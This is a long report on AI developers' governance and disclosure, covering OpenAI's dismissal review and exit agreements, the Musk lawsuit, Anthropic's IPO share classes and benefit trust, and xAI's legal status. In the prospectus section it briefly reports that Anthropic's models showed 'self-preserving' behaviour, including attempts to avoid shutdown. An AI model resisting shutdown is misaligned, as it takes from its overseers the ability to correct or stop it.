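In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of highly capable AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The New Yorker also reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's account of the article. Directors could have used that figure, which is easier to assess than anyone's character, to demand that management keep the promise. But it would have been in operating records, so publishing the bylaws would not have revealed it.

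After Altman's return, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, security or finances. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

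OpenAI relies on that finding, which is narrower than it may sound because a chief executive can mislead directors without obliging them to dismiss him. The summary does not address each accusation, so readers cannot tell whether the lawyers examined the Startup Fund or the investments in OpenAI's business partners.

The full report may not exist. The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report, and six people close to the inquiry told the magazine that this seemed designed to limit transparency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed five exhibits about the review that Musk wanted to keep out of the trial: draft board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about press coverage and a social media post by Murati. The list includes no report, which fits the magazine's account but does not prove it.

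The lawyers may have had an innocent reason for putting little on paper. Musk had sued OpenAI a few days before the review ended, and lawyers often report orally when they expect opponents to demand their documents. OpenAI's directors put Altman back on the board the day they announced the result. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring to go ahead, with conditions. Written findings could have informed the attorneys general's decision, if they had asked for them and OpenAI had not claimed legal privilege. Without a report, they would have had to question the witnesses themselves.

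### The exit agreements

Publication had its most direct effect on OpenAI's exit agreements. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Staff who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who declined to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

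Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity, that he was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the power to do so and had Altman's signature. The signature shows that the terms had passed through the top of the organisation, but it does not prove that he knew about them, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

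Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises and removed the terms from its exit papers. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from reporting problems to regulators.

These agreements did more harm than an ordinary secret because they could stop people from disclosing other secrets to the board, an attorney general or a reporter. If directors had read them in 2023, they could have ordered a change at once. The episode is also the strongest evidence that disclosure can change a company's behaviour. OpenAI gave up the terms without a court order or a new law, though under unusual pressure, including objections from its own staff.

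### What Musk's case proved and left open

Musk asked for $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that he had sued too late.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that jurors had to resolve the time limit first. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that they found Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. He had three years to sue and did so in 2024.

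According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, jurors found both claims against OpenAI and its founders barred, so they did not reach the question about Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had improperly hired away its staff for a rival business. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Musk's allegations against Altman are true.

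The trial evidence is better than a leak in that witnesses gave it under oath and the other side could question them. Because both sides chose exhibits, some embarrassed Musk. In February 2018, as he was leaving OpenAI's board, he told his associate Shivon Zilis to stay "close and friendly" to the organisation while he tried to recruit its staff. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony and described the case as a contest over character.

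The judge also kept the jury from seeing the outcome of the attorneys general's investigations, which would have helped OpenAI, and a former executive's posts about leaving the company, which would have hurt it. The trial record is therefore not a full account of OpenAI's governance.

Several exhibits bear on the value of governing documents. In November 2015, when the founders were still planning the organisation, Altman wrote to Musk that they would "write into the bylaws" a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. An outsider might find OpenAI's first bylaws in its 2016 application for tax exemption, but could not tell from them whether such a rule was in force in 2023, when, according to Musk's lawyers, Altman released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review.

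David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts. If the bylaws did contain the rule, the release would have breached them as well as being bad practice, and an attorney general would have had stronger grounds to intervene.

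Other terms would not have been in the bylaws. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the company's agreements with OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, the agreements gave Microsoft a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. Someone who read only the bylaws could have overestimated the nonprofit's freedom to act.

Some of the documents would have helped OpenAI if more people had seen them. A 2018 term sheet warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Altman sent it to Musk that August. Records of what Musk had been shown, and when, can support a defence that he sued too late, so OpenAI probably benefited in this dispute from having been open with one potential opponent.

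### Congress, the attorneys general and the SEC

In a letter of 8 May 2026, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked OpenAI for much of what it had refused to give WIRED, and more. He requested every conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers since 2015. He also wanted all documents about the audit committee that reviews potential conflicts, and a briefing from a senior official, by 22 May. The new board had set up that committee after Altman's return, but OpenAI never disclosed its findings, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Comer did not issue a subpoena with the letter.

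Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's papers closely before any listing. Altman often cites his lack of equity in OpenAI in his own defence, and in 2018 he told Musk that he liked the idea of holding none and being "completely unconflicted". The attorneys general argued instead that, because he has no direct equity, his finances have only "limited alignment" with OpenAI's success, while he owns large stakes in its business partners.

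The letters from the House inquiry and the attorneys general both cite the same Wall Street Journal reporting from April, so neither independently confirms the allegations. Comer had also supported Musk's work for the federal government the year before. The OpenAI Files drew largely on press reports, court papers and public statements, and contained few new documents. They grouped concerns under restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest, and made the material easier to compare, for instance by setting Altman's investments beside OpenAI's deals.

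The SEC has the strongest means of settling the question of Altman's holdings. Chang (2026) observed in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI's confidential draft prospectus of June 2026 made closer scrutiny of its related-party transactions more likely. During the confidential review, SEC staff can question a company about such deals and press it to disclose more in its prospectus, which the public can read once the company files openly. The SEC releases the questions and answers no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. On 29 September Altman postponed the listing until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The delay also postponed the date by which OpenAI would have to disclose its dealings with companies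 in which Altman has a material interest.

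## What stock-market filings disclosed about Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic went ahead with its listing in 2026. To sell shares, it had to publish the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it had described publicly for three years but never released. Critics had argued since 2024 about how strong the trust was, and their guesses can now be compared with the terms.

### What outsiders knew about the trust

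*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) is an early account of the trust by outside lawyers who had advised Anthropic on it. The trustees, a group of experts in AI and ethics, would gradually gain power over the board. Anthropic had also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a failsafe for an experiment, but did not say how large the supermajority had to be.

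In 2024 critics on the forum LessWrong cited that gap in questioning whether the trust could restrain the company. Stockholders could change the agreement that gave the trustees their power, but nobody outside knew what share of the votes this took or how many votes each investor had. Amazon and Google had put billions of dollars into Anthropic, so a few investors and executives might already have had enough votes to overrule the trust. It would then restrain the company only as long as they wanted it to. The critics did not claim to know this, and they asked Anthropic to settle the matter by publishing the agreement.

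According to Morley and colleagues, readers also noticed that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust, and some suspected that this was a second way to remove trustees. A more innocent explanation is that a purpose trust has no individual beneficiaries to take careless trustees to court, so its founders have to give someone else that right.

Anthropic's investors and clients were worried after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured them that what happened at OpenAI "can't happen to us". The public could not check this assurance.

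One of Anthropic's governing documents, its certificate of incorporation, was already available from Delaware. Readers of an earlier version had learned some voting thresholds but could not tell who held enough stock to meet them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post published on 7 October 2026, described the latest version. Common stockholders elected two of the seven directors, preferred stockholders elected one, and the trust elected four. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

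One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If the board had split 3–3, Amodei would have decided the vote.

The certificate had no provision for stockholders to override the trust. Stockholders could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors was also private. Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque.

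### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, with 33 exhibits. These include five charter and bylaw documents, the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The prospectus describes five classes of shares. The table combines accounts from International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

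| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | No |
| N | Chiefly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
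| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% share does not shrink when Anthropic issues more Class A shares. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses that 50.1% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), and a majority decides (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

A majority of the seven founders, which is four people, directs the whole 50.1% of the vote even if the other three disagree. Because all other votes total 49.9%, those four can win a general stockholder vote against their three co-founders and every outside investor. If only three founders remained and the same rule applied, two would be enough.

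The founders also have ordinary shares. A second Financial Express article puts each founder's holding after the offering at about 3.2% of Class A stock, which carries 1.6% of the total vote, so the four who decide a vote might own about 13% of the Class A shares. When all seven agree, they have about 61% of the general vote. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* gives the same percentage for Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, although he does not need the agreement of three colleagues.

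General votes decide stockholder proposals and elect three of the seven directors. The trust has authority over the other four. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it elects could vote to do so.

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects directors to three of those seats outright but only nominates the fourth, who cannot be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The article says the founders are expected to control that committee. thezvi also treats one of the trust's seats as a special case.

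Anthropic can accurately say that the trust elects a majority of the board, but the trust needs the committee's agreement to complete that majority. The September certificate apparently gave the trust four seats without this condition. Anthropic may have added the condition for the listing, or it may have been in the voting agreement that loops could not read.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. According to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, where she can help decide who fills the trust's fourth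 seat.

### Who can overrule the trust

The critics were right that people other than the trustees could overrule the trust. According to thezvi, the founders can do so while the founders' share exists, if employees who hold Class E stock support them. Employees receive those votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and they lose the stock if they join a rival.

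The founders' share has no fixed end date. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. A supermajority of the founders can also give up the share sooner.

From then on, taking the trust's seats back requires the votes of 85% of all Class A shares, according to The Business Times. That is very hard to reach in a listed company, because many small investors never vote and every missing vote counts against the change. The seven founders hold about 22% of Class A stock, enough to block the change themselves if they keep it. But they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they gave away that proportion of their shares, and the votes with them, they would have less than 5% of the stock.

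Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which carries no general vote, and the founders do not need their support to overrule the trust. The critics were wrong to suspect the two companies. When an unaffiliated buyer acquires their shares, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer gets the votes.

The trust, which some critics feared was "powerless", is well protected against outside investors but much weaker against the founders and their employees acting together. In a dispute about releasing a dangerous model, the trust would most need to question the judgement of those founders and employees. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point. Similarly, thezvi described the trust as a "good governance body, not an AI safety body".

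The trust gains strength once the founders are gone, which creates a different problem. It has no expiry date, and Anthropic has said that the trustees elect their successors, as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit do. The rest of the board would also become harder to replace, because directors would begin serving staggered three-year terms. Stockholders who thought the trustees were careless or mistaken would need the 85%.

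### Deals with investors and insiders

Some of Anthropic's largest backers also sell it computing power. In *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, Rijo (2026) adds up what the company owes those three investors. Some of the terms are in the exhibits, including that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets and that Amazon has accepted a 12% limit on its stake.

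Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, which owes rent every quarter. Under an agreement for up to $42 billion, Anthropic can pay that rent in notes instead of cash, so Broadcom is a lender as well as a supplier. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt.

Such contracts create pressure that the bylaws and the trust agreement do not show. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a product, they would have to consider whether Anthropic might then miss a revenue target and lose some of Google's money. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is, because Anthropic redacted the targets. It also redacted chip prices, the capacity units behind Amazon's funding and several conversion prices. Rijo found these redactions in the commercial agreements, from which rivals could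 learn the most.

Anthropic also disclosed insiders' interests. Each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering. Reed Hastings, a Netflix co-founder whom the trust had elected as a director, held 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he had set up was considering buying up to $300 million more. Christopher Liddell, another of the trust's directors, proposed to buy $3 million in shares. Dario Amodei could vote about 4.6 million shares belonging to charitable funds, which made up less than 0.1% of Class A stock.

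The trustees have no financial stake, but directors they choose may have one. None of this is evidence of misconduct. Anthropic's investors could read about these interests before they bought shares. The values of Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners became public when an opposing lawyer questioned him in court.

### The accounts, and six totals for computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $693 million, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*. Its net loss was $80.7 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that to non-cash accounting charges. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes gained value as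 the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

By 30 June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*.

Anthropic added third-quarter results in its November amendment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion, compared with $16.8 billion in earlier press reports. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, largely because of expensive short-term computing contracts.

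Press reports gave very different totals for what Anthropic had agreed to spend on computing, mostly because the totals included different things. The sum of about $637 billion is from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and the Wall Street Journal's estimate appears in thezvi.

| Total | What it counts | Account |
|---|---|---|
| $269 billion | Contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Rijo |
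| $417 billion | Future minimum payments, chiefly equipment and data-centre leases and cloud commitments | Outlook Business |
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years | Wall Street Journal |
| About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers, including some maximum amounts | Kahawatungu |
| About $800 billion | An overall estimate from the October prospectus | thezvi |
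| $895.4 billion | The completed table of obligations in the November amendment | Rijo |

The lower totals leave out some suppliers or optional spending. The Wall Street Journal counted $252 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Adding the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases gives about $413 billion, so these two items appear to make up most of the $417 billion in minimum payments.

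The $637 billion total may be too high. It matches the sum of four reported items: $269 billion for the three cloud companies, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $120.5 billion for "SpaceXAI and Nvidia compute", and up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented from the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. If the third item already includes the fourth, the total counts up to $86 billion twice.

The November figure is the best measure of Anthropic's total obligations because the company compiled it and it is not limited to named suppliers. It could be higher than the October estimates because it includes obligations that Anthropic had not itemised or contracts it signed later. The Business Times rounds it to $900 billion and reports that nearly all of it is for computing, with some payments due as late as 2045.

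About $70 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. This supports Lévesque's argument about market pressure. It also bears on the trust's powers, since directors who wanted to slow the business down would still have to pay for the computing.

The prospectus has about 94 pages on risks. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, and that its models had shown "self-preserving" behaviour, including attempts to avoid being shut down. Such passages are a poor substitute for an internal safety review because companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. thezvi thought Anthropic had understated both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

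### What came out about xAI

Stock-market disclosure rules applied to xAI through its parent, SpaceX. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic unveils major IPO strategy as first-half losses reach $80 billion*. Its prospectus disclosed a contract under which Anthropic would pay up to $45 billion for computing power, according to the investor site inter.capital. The public could read about one of Anthropic's largest commitments in a competitor's prospectus more than four months before Anthropic published its own.

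The prospectus of xAI's parent, SpaceX, is less useful for understanding how xAI is governed. Investors buy shares in the whole company, including its rockets, satellites and AI, and cannot vote separately on who runs the AI division. The listing also concentrated power in Musk's hands, as The Straits Times notes. Google DeepMind is in a similar position inside Alphabet.

The most important disclosure about xAI's legal form came from a state register. Musk had set the company up in Nevada as a benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from Nevada records, that xAI had given up that status in May 2024, when Musk was accusing OpenAI, in his first lawsuit against it, of abandoning its own public purpose.

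xAI had made no announcement, and about 15 months passed before the change became widely known. Anyone could have found it by asking Nevada for the right document, but few people had a reason to look. As with OpenAI's change of mission, the record was public but hardly anyone noticed it. For a private company, no regulator or stock exchange has to draw attention to an amendment.

### Confidential drafts and OpenAI's delay

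A company that plans to list can keep its prospectus private for months while the SEC reviews it. The process has four steps:

1. The company sends the SEC a draft, which the public cannot see. It may announce that it has done so, as Anthropic did on 1 June 2026 in a notice that gave neither the number of shares nor the price.
2. SEC staff send questions and comments, and the company revises the draft, often several times.
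3. The company files the prospectus publicly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investors' guide, explains that the prospectus and all the earlier drafts must be public at least 15 days before executives begin presenting the offering to investors.
4. Once the SEC has declared the registration effective, the company can sell the shares.

The 15 days are counted back from the presentations, so a company can keep its draft private for as long as it postpones them, and it never has to publish the draft if it abandons the listing. Anthropic took 21 weeks to go from the first step to the third. Its shares were due to start trading on 19 November, which left the public 24 days to study the trust agreement and the accounts.

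Releasing earlier drafts is useful because outsiders could not otherwise have known that Anthropic's table of obligations had been blank since the first confidential version.

Confidential drafts also leak. The Information reported parts of Anthropic's share structure in September, and Reuters saw a copy of the prospectus later that month. Other companies had already disclosed facts about Anthropic in their own SEC filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Amazon, for instance, reported a first-quarter gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in the company.

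OpenAI's draft filing was still private in December 2026, and because the listing has been postponed, OpenAI has no deadline for releasing it. Outsiders know about its finances mainly from leaks and its partners' reports. The Information, for example, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of that year on revenue of about $4.3 billion.

Accurate leaked figures can still mislead, because they often lack the notes that explain them. If a reporter had obtained only Anthropic's net loss, readers would have learned that the company lost $80.7 billion in six months, but not that most of the loss involved no cash or that the company still had more than 90% of the money it had raised.

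## What publication costs a developer

Competitors have been able to read Anthropic's accounts, bylaws and trust agreement only since October 2026, too recently to tell whether any competitor has gained from it. The best evidence on competition comes from Europe, where the law has long required private companies to publish accounts.

### Accounts and competitors

European Union rules require every limited-liability company to publish its financial statements, with a management report on its risks, research and strategy. But member countries can let smaller private companies publish only a short balance sheet, and each country sets its own size threshold. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) uses the differences between these thresholds to test whether forced publication discourages innovation.

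The study covers up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018 and uses a survey that companies answer confidentially. The researchers worked out the typical spread of company sizes in each industry across Europe, then calculated what share of that industry would have to publish under each country's threshold. They compared innovation where the share was high with innovation where it was low. Directly comparing companies above and below a threshold would mislead, because they differ in many ways besides disclosure.

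When the rules covered another 10% of an industry's companies, the share of companies that innovated was about 5% lower, relative to its average. If 40% of companies normally innovated, for example, it would drop to 38%. The average company also spent less on innovation, but total spending in the industry did not fall because a few companies, mostly larger ones, spent more. Companies that had to publish were put at a disadvantage, while their competitors, suppliers and customers benefited from the information.

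Germany, which barely enforced its publication rule until 2007, provided a second test. The reform that year applied only to companies with limited liability, so Breuer and colleagues compared local markets that had many such companies with markets that had few, using data on more than 20,000 companies. They again found fewer innovators, and this time total spending fell too. The losses were mostly in niche markets with only one or two companies, usually small ones. Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* explains that a profit margin can indicate a business's competitive position, so published accounts may show a large competitor which niche is worth entering.

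A company short of money has a further reason to hide its accounts. A stronger rival that knows about the shortage can cut prices or spend heavily until the weaker company closes. Bernard (2016), in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, studied German private companies in the years when most of them ignored the publication rule. Those with tighter finances were more likely to avoid publishing, until the penalties rose. This suggests that companies feared such attacks, but it doesn't show that the attacks happened.

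These findings support the developers' argument about competition, but they apply to AI developers only in part. Europe's largest companies must always publish, so the European study mainly compares smaller companies that had to publish with others that did not. The larger companies in the study lost less from disclosure or even gained, and OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026. AI developers are also not hiding a profitable niche, since their competitors already know that businesses pay well for coding tools.

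Bernard's finding is more relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital, while Alphabet and Meta can fund AI from advertising revenue. If Alphabet knew when a competitor would run out of cash, it could time a price cut to match. But OpenAI has disclosed that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and its internal targets have leaked. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's November revenue was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Competitors therefore already know much of what a small German company could have kept private.

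Both studies cover financial reporting, so neither is evidence that publishing bylaws or a conflict-of-interest policy helps a competitor. Breuer and colleagues also point out that a company may cite competition to hide another reason for opposing transparency.

### What judges agreed to seal

In court, a company that wants to keep a document secret has to persuade a judge who has no stake in its business. In the federal courts of California and other western states, the public can normally see court records. A party that wants to seal one must usually give "compelling reasons", supported by specific facts, and the judge weighs them against the public's interest in access. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in Apple's dispute with Rivos that this test applies to most court records. A weaker test, "good cause", applies to papers that have little to do with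 the merits of a case, such as many filed in disputes over the exchange of evidence.

Parties argue over which test applies because the choice can decide the outcome. In a copyright case described by Magistrate Judge van Keulen (2025), Anthropic relied on the weaker test, while the publishers suing it argued for the stricter one. Anthropic argued that disclosure would give competitors and potential partners "unfair insights" into its strategy, including the relative importance of Claude and its market share.

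Even under the stricter test, judges in the district have sealed unpublished details of companies' strategy, transactions, finances and corporate structure. A developer could cite those rulings to argue for keeping an unusual ownership arrangement secret, though it would still need to show a specific harm.

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote "This is a public trial" and added that the high profile of some parties and witnesses did not warrant special privileges. The table gives examples from that order and from a second one issued nine days later.

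| Material | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| Filings in a dispute over evidence about Musk's private life and politics | Refused most of the sealing requests; let Musk black out one sentence |
| Parts of an expert's deposition, in a dispute over the expert's family litigation | Sealed them |
| "Competitively sensitive" passages in the deposition of Musk's damages expert | Postponed the decision on Microsoft's request |
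| Microsoft's proprietary documents | Told the parties to negotiate |
| Exhibits admitted at trial | Told the lawyers to make them public by 3 p.m. each day |

The judge ruled on the sealing requests in footnotes, with almost no reasoning, so what she protected is clearer than why. She readily protected an expert's family matters and took commercial information seriously enough to give the parties time. She also closed a hearing in April, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026), so parts of the case stayed private even though the trial was public.

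In September 2025, a magistrate judge in the same case had rejected a broader claim by OpenAI, which wanted to withhold planning documents about its move towards a for-profit structure. OpenAI argued that the documents could influence a future takeover bid by Musk or future investments by Microsoft. *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over. The ruling weakens OpenAI's claim of harm only somewhat, because the documents went to Musk's side and not to the public. A court can forbid a party to publish documents it receives this way.

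### Documents that helped other opponents

The clearest harm to OpenAI from publication was more litigation. In Musk's lawsuit, the court unsealed documents that revealed a notebook kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Newspapers and authors who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York had not known about it until then. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they asked their own judge for parts of it on 30 January, arguing that it could help determine whether OpenAI's use of their work was legal.

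The copyright plaintiffs suing OpenAI succeeded in a discovery dispute in March, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports. In May, three days after OpenAI beat Musk in court, the same judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella from Musk's case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the testimony could reveal inconsistencies about how commercial OpenAI's use of the works was. Although OpenAI had won Musk's case, the evidence from it was still useful to other opponents.

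This supports developers' fear of lawsuits, at least for records of what executives thought and said. Advocates of disclosure do not propose publishing executives' diaries. A published bylaw could also prompt a lawsuit, but it would help a plaintiff less because it contains a rule and no evidence of anyone's motives. Someone who has already sued can usually obtain the bylaws, so keeping them secret mainly protects a developer from people who would sue only after reading them.

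Publication is also hard to reverse. In August 2024 a federal court in California ordered X, Musk's social media company, to unseal a list of its owners, which named nearly 100 investors. An appeals court dismissed X's appeal a year later because X could not justify resealing a document that had already spread across the internet, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Anoke v. X Corp*. A developer that is unsure about a document can start with a redacted version and release more later, but it cannot make published text secret again.

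### Whether people stop writing things down

The evidence that disclosure makes people write less is suggestive but thin. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal discussion of the Helion investment for fear of ending up in court, and the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal reportedly produced no written report. After Musk bid for OpenAI's assets, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that Musk's side had explained a lack of documents by saying the bidders' communications were "primarily oral" (The Star, *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta*, 2025).

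That is an opponent's summary of what Musk's side said, and OpenAI's lawyers doubted the explanation. Bidders may also prefer to talk because it is faster. In all three examples, any fear was of a court order or an opposing lawyer. A developer faces that danger whether or not it publishes anything, so withholding documents does little to restore candour.

The US Federal Reserve offers a better test because its interest-rate committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings five years after they took place. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared discussions before and after that decision and found that members became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found evidence that members conformed more but also prepared better, and judged the better preparation to be the stronger effect.

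Unlike members of a central bank's committee, company directors can face lawsuits from shareholders. They can also move a difficult conversation to the telephone more easily, because the committee must meet formally to set interest rates. The Federal Reserve published full transcripts, whereas most company minutes are short summaries. The Federal Reserve's experience is a reason to expect some loss of open disagreement if a developer published full records of its meetings, even after a long delay.

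### Security and redaction

The National Council of Nonprofits cited a disaster-recovery plan to WIRED as an example of a document that an organisation has good reason to withhold, because it could help an intruder. Such a plan describes how staff would restore computer systems after a fire or an attack. It may reveal where the organisation keeps its backups, who can access them and which systems would be down longest.

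Redacting the sensitive passages can deal with much of this. An organisation could remove locations, names and technical settings from the plan, but leave in the job titles of those responsible, how often staff test the plan and when the board last reviewed it. If too little remains to be useful, it could publish a short statement of those facts instead. Bylaws rarely need redaction, so the example does not help defend OpenAI's refusal to provide the documents that WIRED requested.

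Companies can also exaggerate a security risk. OpenAI and the newspapers suing it asked Judge Wang to keep parts of some court filings secret. OpenAI described the contents as "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats" and as proprietary information about its technology and business. Wang refused the request in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). Her refusal is a reason to have someone other than the developer check such claims, though it doesn't show that all of them are unfounded.

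Redaction works better in court because the judge can read the hidden passage and reject the request to redact it, as happened with most of the requests about Musk. A developer that posts its own documents could black out an embarrassing clause and call it a security matter. An attorney general or an outside auditor could check for this by comparing the redacted copy with the original. Someone also has to read every page before release, which takes little time for a set of bylaws but a lot for years of internal reviews.

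### Investors and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic disclosed its governance and accounts before selling shares to the public, so its listing gives some evidence of how investors respond to disclosure. Its financial disclosures may have lowered what investors were willing to pay. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers put a fair valuation at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered it to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. Their estimates fell again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, after the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November.

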